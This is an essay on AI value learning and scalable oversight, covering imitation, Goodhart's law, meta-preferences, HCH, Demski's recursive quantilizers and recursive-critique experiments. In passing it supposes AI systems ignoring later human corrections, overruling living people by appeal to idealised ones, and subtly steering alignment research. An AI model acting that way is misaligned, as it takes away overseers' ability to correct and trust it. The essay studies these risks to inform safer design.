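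He worries about the pressure to compete with other AI systems. As designers increase the speed and number of copies, the whole system may stop reflecting the values of its human-like parts, much as a bureaucracy full of decent people can treat someone in a way none of them would defend. And if the designers want the copies to reason better than people as well as faster, they have to decide what counts as better, which again depends on meta-preferences.

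### A copy has its own ends

A perfect copy would also have the person's desires, but it would want those things for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example. A robot that watches someone in the morning can learn that he wants coffee, but "we don't want the robot to want coffee", and it should instead want him to have some.

Two people with identical preferences can still conflict, for example when each wants the last slice of cake for himself. A copy of the man would want to spend its own evenings watching videos, and it would hate taking orders if he does. It would be at most as loyal to him as he would be to someone exactly like himself.

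*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a game in which a human and a robot both score points according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows it. This gives the robot a reason to find out what the human wants and the human a reason to teach it. For example, a human making coffee might explain the steps and show the robot where the spare supplies are instead of just letting it watch, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

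This makes the robot serve the person, but it assumes he knows his own reward function. The man with the videos can't teach a system whether his wish to read is really his own, because he hasn't decided.

The designers could keep imitation but change what the system imitates. They could have it copy the man's answers to the question "What would be best for you tonight?" and then act on those answers for him. They could also record a good carer or secretary, whose job is to act for someone else. A planner that takes the man's judgements as its objective already avoids the problem, as long as "I" in those judgements still refers to the man.

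A perfect copy of a carer would still have the carer's own goals. If she loses patience near the end of a long shift, so would the copy. If the designers removed this impatience, they would be deciding which parts of her behaviour belong to good care, and the system would no longer be an exact imitation.

### If we can't trust the copy, can we trust the builders?

The commenter also offered Steiner a more general defence of copying. They quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying he considered Paul Christiano and another researcher, Carl Shulman, "reasonably aligned". Yudkowsky would be more or less content for someone to give them the keys to the universe if he expected them to hand the keys back later. The commenter asked whether Steiner agreed that a faithful copy of a benevolent person would lead to a good outcome. If not, the commenter argued, there seemed to be no hope, because people are going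 to build advanced AI, and if no human is fit to act, no human is fit to build it properly.

Steiner answered that a copy of Christiano would probably go on working on the alignment problem, which might be useful but would be "passing the buck". He conceded that the copy might instead deal with the urgent dangers and then solve the problem, in which case it wouldn't matter who had passed the problem on. He also said he had meant a system that copies human decisions rather than a whole mind, in the way that an image classifier copies the labels people give to pictures. Such a system might reproduce Christiano's answers without being able to carry on his research.

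The commenter's argument works against anyone who demands perfection from the copy but not from its builders. I don't think it shows that trusting the builders commits us to trusting the copy, because their jobs are different. Someone can be competent to choose a surgeon without being competent to operate. The builders also work in familiar conditions, with colleagues who can argue with them and stop them, and a copy in charge of the future might have none of these advantages. Yudkowsky's remark also depends heavily on the keys being returned.

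Copying may be easier to defend as a first step, which is roughly how *Goodhart* treats it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* adds that the less human-like a system's motivations are, the harder it is for people to make sure that they carry over safely to new situations. This supports starting with human-like systems but doesn't imply that developers should never go beyond them.

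Dai has suggested a temporary role for imitation. The AI system's final goal would refer to what a group of idealised people would conclude after long reflection in a safe and familiar virtual environment. The system couldn't compute this at first, so its designers would give it the hint that learning from actual people, perhaps by imitating them, is a good way to serve that goal. If actual people's values later became corrupted, the system might by then be powerful enough to stop relying on those people and work out the idealised group's conclusions directly.

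A commenter objected that people in a difficult situation may judge it better than idealised people reasoning about it from safety. Another replied that the idealised people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their views, and the first accepted this. Dai's suggestion still has the problems of ideal advisers, since someone has to choose how to idealise people. It also means that the system might one day overrule living people because of what hypothetical people would say. The living people could hardly tell whether their values were corrupt or the system had made a mistake.

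### By what standard does a perfect copy fall short?

A perfect copy of human judgement can be wrong only if there is a standard it fails to meet. If only human judgement makes an outcome good, and the copy always agrees with it, it is hard to see what that standard could be.

Those who believe that people have true values, and can be wrong about them, think a perfect copy of human judgement would not be good enough, because it would be wrong wherever people are wrong. People usually also assume true values when they apply Goodhart's law to AI. Under this law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it hard. In Steiner's example, trainers at a pool rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they brought in, and the dolphins learned to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces.

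In the simplest mathematical version, the measure M is the true value G plus a random error:

M = G + error

Suppose G and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Plans with a given score on M then have an average true value of M/2. A plan that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 10 is worth 5, so the shortfall grows from 2 to 5 as the search finds higher-scoring plans. The shortfall can be much larger if the search reaches situations where M and G are no longer related.

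Steiner uses "Absolute Goodhart" for the view that people have true values and that whatever values a system learns are only a measure of them. This view makes value learning look hopeless, because a powerful system would find the places where the learned values differ from the true ones. Steiner objects that there are no such true values. In his talk on meta-preferences, he said that our preferences "aren't really written in Fortran on the inside of our skulls". He thinks a person's preferences exist only as parts of some model of that person.

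He illustrates this with two of his own preferences. When he says he likes dancing, he is thinking of his day as a series of activities, such as dancing, taking the bus or playing computer games. When he says he likes the taste of sugar, he is thinking of sensations that last a few seconds. Both models are useful, but a system that relied only on the second might conclude that he should never go dancing and should instead stay at home eating sugar continually.

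Steiner thinks this would obviously be bad, and he can explain why without appealing to true values. The plan is terrible under the model in which he likes dancing, and a more detailed model that covered both activities might reject it too. But he doesn't want the system to just use the most detailed model available, because that would imply that he wanted whatever he did, or even that he wants to obey the laws of physics. He also has preferences about how a system should model him and resolve conflicts between his preferences, and the sugar plan violates those too.

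His "Relative Goodhart" therefore compares models with one another. Optimising hard for one model of a person tends to produce outcomes that are bad according to other reasonable models of that person, particularly the models that come to mind when people talk about what they want. A value learner behaves badly if it does this, if it models people in ways they object to, or if it changes the world so much that it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences.

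The two versions of the law lead to different decisions. Steiner imagines choosing a meal using ten models of his tastes. Nine rate a certain meal 2 out of 10, and the last rates it 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, far above the score of any ordinary meal. If exactly one model were true and each were equally likely to be that one, going by the average would be reasonable, and he should order the meal. If the models are all just useful descriptions of him, the score of 1,000 is a sign that one of them is being used outside the range where it works. Steiner would then give more weight to the models that give lower scores and order something else.

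A perfect copy of human judgement can therefore fall short by a human standard, because people also judge how a system uses their judgement. A system that reproduces the man's nine evenings of videos fits a model of him as someone who wants whatever he does. It does badly by another reasonable model, in which he is a reader with a bad habit, and this is how he wants others to see him. A copy that included his opinions about how to model him would contain the grounds for criticising the copy itself, although it might never act on them.

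When the target has bounded depth, it therefore matters at which level he holds those opinions. If he objects at level 3 to how a system combines his judgements at levels 1 and 2, a target that ends at level 2 omits the objection. The system then matches its target perfectly but still treats him in a way he rejects.

This answer leads back to the regress of models. Steiner accepts the circularity, but it makes the result depend on where the system starts. Its designers have to give it some initial idea of which models are reasonable, and even whose values it should learn. They also need a reason to exclude Armstrong and Mindermann's model in which every preference is reversed.

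Steiner thinks people who look for true values can't avoid such choices either. He challenges them to explain how their favourite method models a person and why that is a good way to do it, and then to compare it with reasonable alternatives.

Steiner's view has more trouble with mistakes that everyone shares. A slave-owner in a society that approves of slavery might approve of it himself at every level of reflection. Every reasonable model of him might then imply that he wants to keep his slaves. Steiner could look for a conflict with something else the owner cares about, such as fairness or pity, and would probably find one. If there were none, he would have to say that a system that helped the owner did wrong only by our standards, not by the owner's. Someone who believes in true values can say that the system did wrong regardless of anyone's standards. But they then have to explain how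 a system could learn this when all its evidence comes from people, most of whom approve of slavery.

Demski's comparison with language suggests a position between these two. He describes norms as the result of a complex negotiation between people, so what is correct doesn't depend on any one person's judgement or on a value independent of everyone's judgement. The people the owner enslaves are also parties to that negotiation, and a perfect copy of his judgement would leave theirs out.

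## Do methods without a fixed last level do better?

A target that stops at level 2 can't take account of an objection that the man with the videos raises at level 3. The generator view avoids this problem by modelling the mind that makes all his judgements. A good enough model would produce his judgements at every level, including levels he has never reached.

The system still has to choose between models of him, and it does this by looking for one that approves of itself. A simple search would go like this:

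1. Build a rough model of the man from his behaviour and statements.
2. Use the model to predict how he would want others to understand him.
3. Revise the model to fit this prediction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model stops changing.

The search might begin with a model of him as someone who wants whatever he does. This model still includes what he says about himself, so it predicts that he would rather be seen as a reader with a bad habit. The revised model describes him that way and predicts that he would also want others to know he isn't sure where his wish to read came from. The next revision adds this doubt and predicts that he would accept the description. Asking again gives the same answer, so the search has reached a fixed point and no level comes last.

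Self-approval is a weak test, though. A model of a man who loves videos, and is happy for everyone to know it, would pass too. Steiner also wanted the fixed point to roughly match people's views in easy cases, which excludes absurd models but doesn't help much here. Both models imply that the man wouldn't want anyone to smash his television, but they differ on how he wants to spend his evenings, which is the case he needs help with.

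### A person with a thousand helpers

Steiner saw a hint of the generator view in research on iterated amplification, a way of training AI systems that Paul Christiano proposed. Its ideal is a thought experiment called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". It works as follows:

1. Someone puts a question to the man, such as "Should I try to become a reader?", and gives him an hour to answer.
2. He can send smaller questions to copies of himself, such as "What did I enjoy about the last novel I finished?" or "When did I start to feel guilty about videos?"
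3. Each copy also has an hour, and can send still smaller questions to further copies.
4. The answers come back up, and each person uses the ones he receives to write his own.

Suppose each person asks ten copies and there are three rounds of delegation. The man asks 10 copies, those 10 ask 100 in total, and those 100 ask 1,000. That makes 1,111 people in all, and the last 1,000 have nobody to ask.

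Iterated amplification doesn't require real copies of the man. A model learns to answer as he does, he then answers harder questions with the model's help, and a new model learns to imitate the two of them together. Each repetition adds roughly one round of delegation. Demski (2020) points out in *Recursive Quantilizers II* that a human makes the final decisions at every stage. He thinks this may make the method safer but may also limit what it can do, because it depends on how well people break problems into parts.

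The depth of delegation is separate from the level of preference. Choosing a restaurant is a level 0 question, but it could occupy all 1,111 people. "Do I stand by my suspicion of my parents?" concerns a level 2 judgement, and one person could answer it alone. Demski notes that a system trained in this way can learn to answer questions about people's values, about how to learn those values, and about how to decide how to learn them. HCH therefore doesn't limit the level of preference, but somebody in the tree has to think of asking the higher-level question. A person who asks too many questions about how to answer questions will also never answer any.

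### Why the tree needs a bottom

If delegation never ended, nobody would have to answer unaided, and the tree's answer could be almost anything. For example, if everyone repeats what his helpers tell him, "read more" is a consistent answer for the whole tree, but so is "smash the television", because each person's answer would match his helpers'.

People usually add something of their own, which helps. Suppose they rate from 0 to 100 how far the man should stand by his wish to read. Each person's own thinking points to 60, but he gives a weight *d* to his helpers' average *x* and only 1 − *d* to his own view. In an endless tree, the answer must satisfy:

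*x* = (1 − *d*) · 60 + *d* · *x*

If *d* is less than 1, the only solution is 60. If *d* is exactly 1, every number is a solution.

Replying to Steiner, Demski recommended keeping the tree finite because of the danger. He suggested giving each question a budget for further delegation, or a random chance that the tree stops growing. Real people then answer the questions at the bottom, and all the answers higher up depend on theirs. He also thought a finite tree was closer to what careful training would produce.

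A budget brings a finite depth back, and with it the question of how deep to go. Suppose the people in the bottom row, who have no help, give a hasty answer of 20. After *n* rounds, the top answer is:

60 − 40*d*ⁿ

After three rounds, the result is 55 if people give their helpers half the weight, but only 31 if they give them nine tenths. In the second case, a fourth round would raise the result to 34 but require 11,111 people. So the designers can ignore the exact depth only if people give enough weight to their own judgment.

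A target that stops at level 2 ignores any level 3 preference, however important. People in a tree with three rounds can consider a preference at any level, but they have to accept somebody's unaided answers about it. If everyone in the tree makes the same mistake, more rounds won't remove it. Demski objected that if we noticed systematic flaws in how HCH reasons, we would have no systematic way to correct them. Someone replied that HCH could work out better ways to reason if it had enough people and time. That may be true of flaws the man can recognise when someone points them out, but every helper shares his blind spots.

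### Learning at every level

Demski calls his own approach "learning normativity", and his comparison with how children learn a language comes from it. It starts from a recurring problem. Designers can't write down a person's values, so they have the system learn them. They then have to specify how it should learn, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that they can't work this out from observation alone. They could have the system learn how to learn, but they would have to specify that too. Each added level seems to help, but designers still have to write a new rule by hand.

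Demski wanted a system that learns at all these levels at once. He assumed that no piece of feedback is certain to be right, and that nobody can write a perfect loss function (the rule that scores a system during training) at any level. The system should therefore be able to revise its interpretation of feedback. It might learn that a person's judgements are worse just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad".

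Demski's *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) says that people can give explicit feedback at only finitely many of the infinite levels, so lessons have to carry over from one level to another. Otherwise the system would stay too uncertain about the higher levels to learn much at the lower ones. Suppose the man says that his judgement is better at breakfast than at midnight. The system can use this when it hears about his videos, his wish to read and his theory of his parents. It could also use it at level 7, where he has never had an opinion.

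In the comments on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski explains how one correction could reach every level. Suppose people correct a judgement that the system made at level 3:

1. Training removes versions of the system that make this mistake. The same compact program has to answer questions at all levels, so whatever caused the mistake probably affected other levels, and they change too.
2. The correction is itself an example of how to judge a level 3 judgement, so it provides a lesson for level 4.
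3. Level 5 has to approve of a level 4 that would make this correction, level 6 has to approve of that level 5, and so on.

The system can also work upwards from what people do. People probably endorse the ways they habitually reason, but the system should learn from the exceptions, which would include the man's nine evenings of videos.

*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* rejects a design that might seem simpler, in which a separate part of the system watches the rest, because nothing would watch that part. Someone suggested letting the watching part occasionally modify itself. Demski replied that the system's confidence in an idea could then depend on its existing confidence in that same idea, and he didn't know how it should update such beliefs on new information. Armstrong had set aside preferences that refer to themselves for a similar reason.

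By *Complete Feedback* (2024), a post in his collection *Pointing at Normativity*, Demski was arguing that people must be able to give feedback on everything in a system, including its hypotheses. If they can only reward its actions by pressing a button, the hypothesis that the button itself is what matters will predict the rewards perfectly, so no reward can count against it. Demski considers complete feedback in some sense necessary for safety, but he left open what anyone could prove about how well such a system would learn.

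### Selecting systems that select systems

Demski built a proposal out of quantilizers to show that his requirements weren't impossible to meet. A quantilizer is a system that limits how hard it searches for good options. It starts with a trusted distribution, a source of random options that are rarely disastrous, such as the plans a sensible friend might suggest for the evening. It ranks the options by some measure of value and picks at random from the best fraction, *q*. With 100 suggestions and *q* at 10%, it picks one of the top ten. If the trusted distribution produces a catastrophe with probability *c*, the quantilizer does so with probability at most *c*/*q*, even if the measure of value is badly wrong.

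The recursive version applies this to its own standards. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, the options are AI systems that answer questions:

1. People provide a trusted distribution of such systems and a rule for scoring them.
2. The quantilizer selects from the best fraction.
3. One selected system answers the question "Which systems are safe to choose from?" Another, selected independently, answers "How should we score them?"
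4. These answers replace the ones people gave, and the process repeats until another round would change nothing.

The result is a fixed point, like the model that approves of itself, but no system ever marks its own work.

Demski checked his original version against his list and found two main failures. First, it couldn't reinterpret feedback, because each piece changed the system permanently. Second, general lessons mostly couldn't be applied to the starting systems. A harmful starting system could select successors that looked harmless but had hidden flaws, and then disappear. People could find and remove harmful starting systems one by one, but this wouldn't teach the process to recognise others like them.

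The second version is meant to fix both problems. In the first round, the system takes all human feedback literally, so people can always rule out bad behaviour. In later rounds, it works out what they meant. But this works as described only if people give all their feedback at the start. In practice, they would add more as they watched the system develop, and by then it might be so confident they were wrong that it ignored them. Demski thought engineers would have to find a way around this.

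He also began to doubt that quantilizers were the right starting point, because the limit on risk gets weaker with each round. Suppose *c* is one in a million and *q* is 1%. After one round, the chance of catastrophe is at most 1 in 10,000. If the next round starts from that result, the limit is 1 in 100, and after a third round it is 1, so it no longer rules anything out. The process could still be safe if each round were much better than the last at spotting catastrophes. A comment below the post suggests requiring the risk to halve each time. Risks of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 20,000 and so on would then add up to at most 1 in 5,000. But earlier systems would have to estimate the risk, and one bad estimate could cause the catastrophe.

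The trusted distribution may be impossible to find. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has the values people want, and five in 1,000 have other values that are just as coherent but would be disastrous. Picking out the good ones requires a *q* of about 0.001, while *c* is at least 0.005. The limit *c*/*q* is then about 5 or more, so it gives no protection even in the first round.

### Would five levels do?

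Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reviewed both posts for his *Alignment Newsletter* and doubted that people could give good feedback at arbitrarily high levels. He wrote that when people think about how to think, they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. He also thought Demski might be asking for too much, since it might be enough for a method to interpret feedback well enough and give the system a decent idea of what being helpful means.

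In the discussion below *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski answered that his system only had to be able to use feedback at any level, and didn't require people to give it. Shah then asked whether Demski would accept the same system capped at five levels if people turned out to have nothing useful to offer from level 6 upwards.

Demski said that how a system should handle levels where people fail depends on why they fail. If people fail at level 6 only because they can't keep that many levels in mind, a system that simply extended their behaviour upwards would learn the same confusion. He wanted it to reason as if it had received the feedback people would give with more working memory, as long as they agreed that this would make them better judges. This relies on a kind of idealisation, because it changes the conditions under which people judge as well as the level. If people didn't agree,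 the system would have little reason to go beyond what they could do.

Demski also had no particular level at which he wanted to stop, and didn't think a cap of 1,000 would improve the research. The same problems had appeared at several levels, and each time researchers were tempted to move up one more, so he wanted a theory that covered every level. Shah agreed that replacing this aim with a fixed number would be a mistake. He was less sure that Demski's machinery was necessary, because a simple training method can produce a system with a subtler understanding than the method itself contains, and people seem to apply the same rules of thumb at every level without anyone having designed them to.

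Their disagreement about whether an imperfect method would be good enough depended more on what each of them expected from AI. Shah didn't think anyone needed a method that worked for arbitrarily capable systems, because developers could notice when a method was starting to fail and fix it, provided that the failure didn't prevent them from doing so. For example, a system could act freely only in situations on an approved list and follow a safe routine elsewhere, and developers could lengthen the list over time. Demski worried that a system slightly more capable than any human, with slightly wrong values, could do a lot of damage, perhaps by steering alignment research in a bad direction. Shah answered that developers would be able to inspect and test the system throughout training, so any flaw they missed would probably have little effect.

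Limited depth is less of a problem for Shah's approach, because a limit of two levels doesn't have to be right forever if developers can add another when two prove too few. But the system has to let them add it, and they have to notice that something is missing. The man could complain about a bad recommendation the next morning, but it is much less clear who would complain about a mistake that took ten years to show.

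### The starting point

Steiner liked Demski's agenda but wasn't sure that a fixed point achieves much unless the starting point is already benign in quite a strong sense. A small model shows why. Suppose some fraction *p* of the candidate systems have good values and the rest share the same bad ones. In each round, three randomly chosen systems vote on which kind to keep, and each votes for its own kind. The fraction of good systems in the next round is:

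3*p*² − 2*p*³

If 60% of the systems are good at the start, the share rises to 65% after one round, 72% after two and 99.8% after six. If only 40% are good at the start, the share falls to 0.2% after six rounds. Either way, the systems end up approving of one another completely, so nobody could tell from their approval which of the two had happened.

Demski largely agreed. He said we should be sceptical of a fixed point unless humanlike deliberation led to it, since consistency alone isn't enough. He hoped a good start would put the system in a basin of attraction, a region from which repeated correction leads to the same good result. People might start it off with a lot of feedback and let it revise itself only a little at a time. But he thought it would be hard to tell where the basin ends.

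In their 2021 review of the agenda, Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman add that a level that judges itself depends heavily on its starting assumptions, and that different processes of self-examination might reach different conclusions. They also point out that combining all the levels in one learner only works if there is a finite amount to learn from them. If each higher level kept raising considerations that mattered more than those from the level below, sharing information between levels would never be enough.

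A commenter on Demski's original post proposed another route to a fixed point. The system would treat everything people give it as an attempt to communicate, and consider why they chose that message over others. In the word game Codenames, a player who hears the clue "blue" can reason that it probably doesn't mean sky and water, since "weather" would have been a better clue for those. The system could also treat its own program as a message from its designers and so recognise a mistake in it, which would let it question the level that other methods take for granted. But it would have to interpret that message using the program's own model of communication, and the commenter conceded that no theory showed the system could get beyond that model.

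### Critiques of critiques

Nobody has tested whether people's views about their own preferences settle down in this way. The closest experiments test whether judging gets easier as people move further from the original question. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, recruited 32 graduates, most of them experienced in labelling data, to work on multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams. Some answered the questions directly. Others saw two people's answers, with their reasoning, and wrote a critique that ended with their own answer. Still others saw two such critiques, as well as the original answers, and judged between them.

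A critique of a critique draws on five pieces of work, namely two answers, two critiques and itself. A fair comparison is therefore with a majority vote among five people who answered directly. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Test | One answer | Vote of five answers | Critique | Critique of a critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 58.1 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 82.5 | 90.6 |
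| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 78.7 | 84.4 |
| Reasoning about figures | 65.0 | 78.1 | 75.0 | 79.7 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 85.9 |

Accuracy rose at each step in all five tests, and people's confidence rose or stayed the same. But much of the improvement came from combining several people's work. A critique of a critique was between 1.6 and 8.8 percentage points more accurate than the vote. Each test had 64 questions, so 1.6 points is one question.

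Wen and colleagues added a third order, a critique of critiques of critiques, for two of the tests. Accuracy rose again, from 60.9% to 67.2% in English and from 90.6% to 93.8% in mathematics, where the increase amounts to two questions.

The results were less regular when the same people judged the work of AI models, on harder tests where the models mostly did better than they did. Here the models wrote the answers and all the earlier critiques, and a person gave only the final judgement:

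| Test and model | Person's own answer | Critique | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger model | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Seeing the models' work helped people a lot. People were less accurate at the third order than at the second in three cases out of four, though the differences are small enough to be chance. For an overseer deciding how many rounds to run, this suggests stopping after two.

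When AI models judged their own work without people, the gains were weak. The results are more relevant to values when split by whether the judged work was right. With each order of critique, Google's Gemma 2 9B got better at choosing between a right and a wrong piece of work, and its accuracy rose from 42.3% to 51.1%. But it became less likely to reach the right answer when both pieces were wrong. Its first-order critiques did so 13.6% of the time, compared with 4.8% at the second order and 2.7% at the third. Qwen2.5 14B almost never did so at any order. Both models are from 2024 and much weaker than current ones, so newer systems may do better.

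Shared mistakes matter more than other mistakes for HCH and for fixed points, where every judge comes from the same source. If the man learned from his parents both to feel guilty about videos and to distrust his own excuses, his level 1 and level 2 judgements could agree because they have the same cause.

The exam questions also had right answers, while the man's question about his parents may not have one. Every critique in the experiment, whatever its order, was about the same exam question, so order is more like depth of delegation than level of preference. The results give some support to the idea that several rounds of checking help people judge the material they are given. They don't show that people know what they want to want better than they know what they want.

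No direct follow-up seems to have appeared in 2026, but a small study raises a related problem. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement could mean that the critique helped them see the paper clearly, or that it steered them all the same way. According to the study, a detailed critique can shape people's judgement through the points it selects and how it presents them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the wider field, says it is too early to rank methods that build up human oversight in layers, because there is little evidence from open-ended work.

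### What each method needs from people

The generator view removes the fixed last level, but it asks for more at the beginning. The patch view, which stops when further corrections would be too small to matter, asks for something different again:

| | Bounded depth | Fixed point | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people have to provide | Reliable judgements up to the last level | A benign start, and lessons that hold at every level | Good estimates of how strongly they would correct each preference |
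| How it can go wrong | The last judgement is a mistake | It settles on a bad model that approves of itself | A later correction is large, or adds a new preference |
| Can it correct its own last level? | No | It has no last level, but judges itself by standards that grew out of its starting point | Only if it keeps checking after the corrections have become small |

One practical advantage of bounded depth over a fixed point is that the man can say whether he holds a level 2 judgement that a system attributes to him. He can't do this with the result of a million rounds of revision, especially if the system has a good explanation for why he would disagree. A finite HCH tree is in between, because he could at least read any one person's hour of work and check whether it was sensible.

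The choice of starting point may also be harder to see than a choice of level. Park and colleagues found that interviews with people improved an AI system's predictions of their opinions much more than its predictions of what they did with money. A model of the man that starts from interviews might therefore represent him as a reader who needs help with a bad habit. One that starts from his viewing history might represent him as a contented viewer who sometimes says what he thinks people want to hear. If each model then meets its own standards, the designers have decided how he spends his evenings by choosing which data to collect first.
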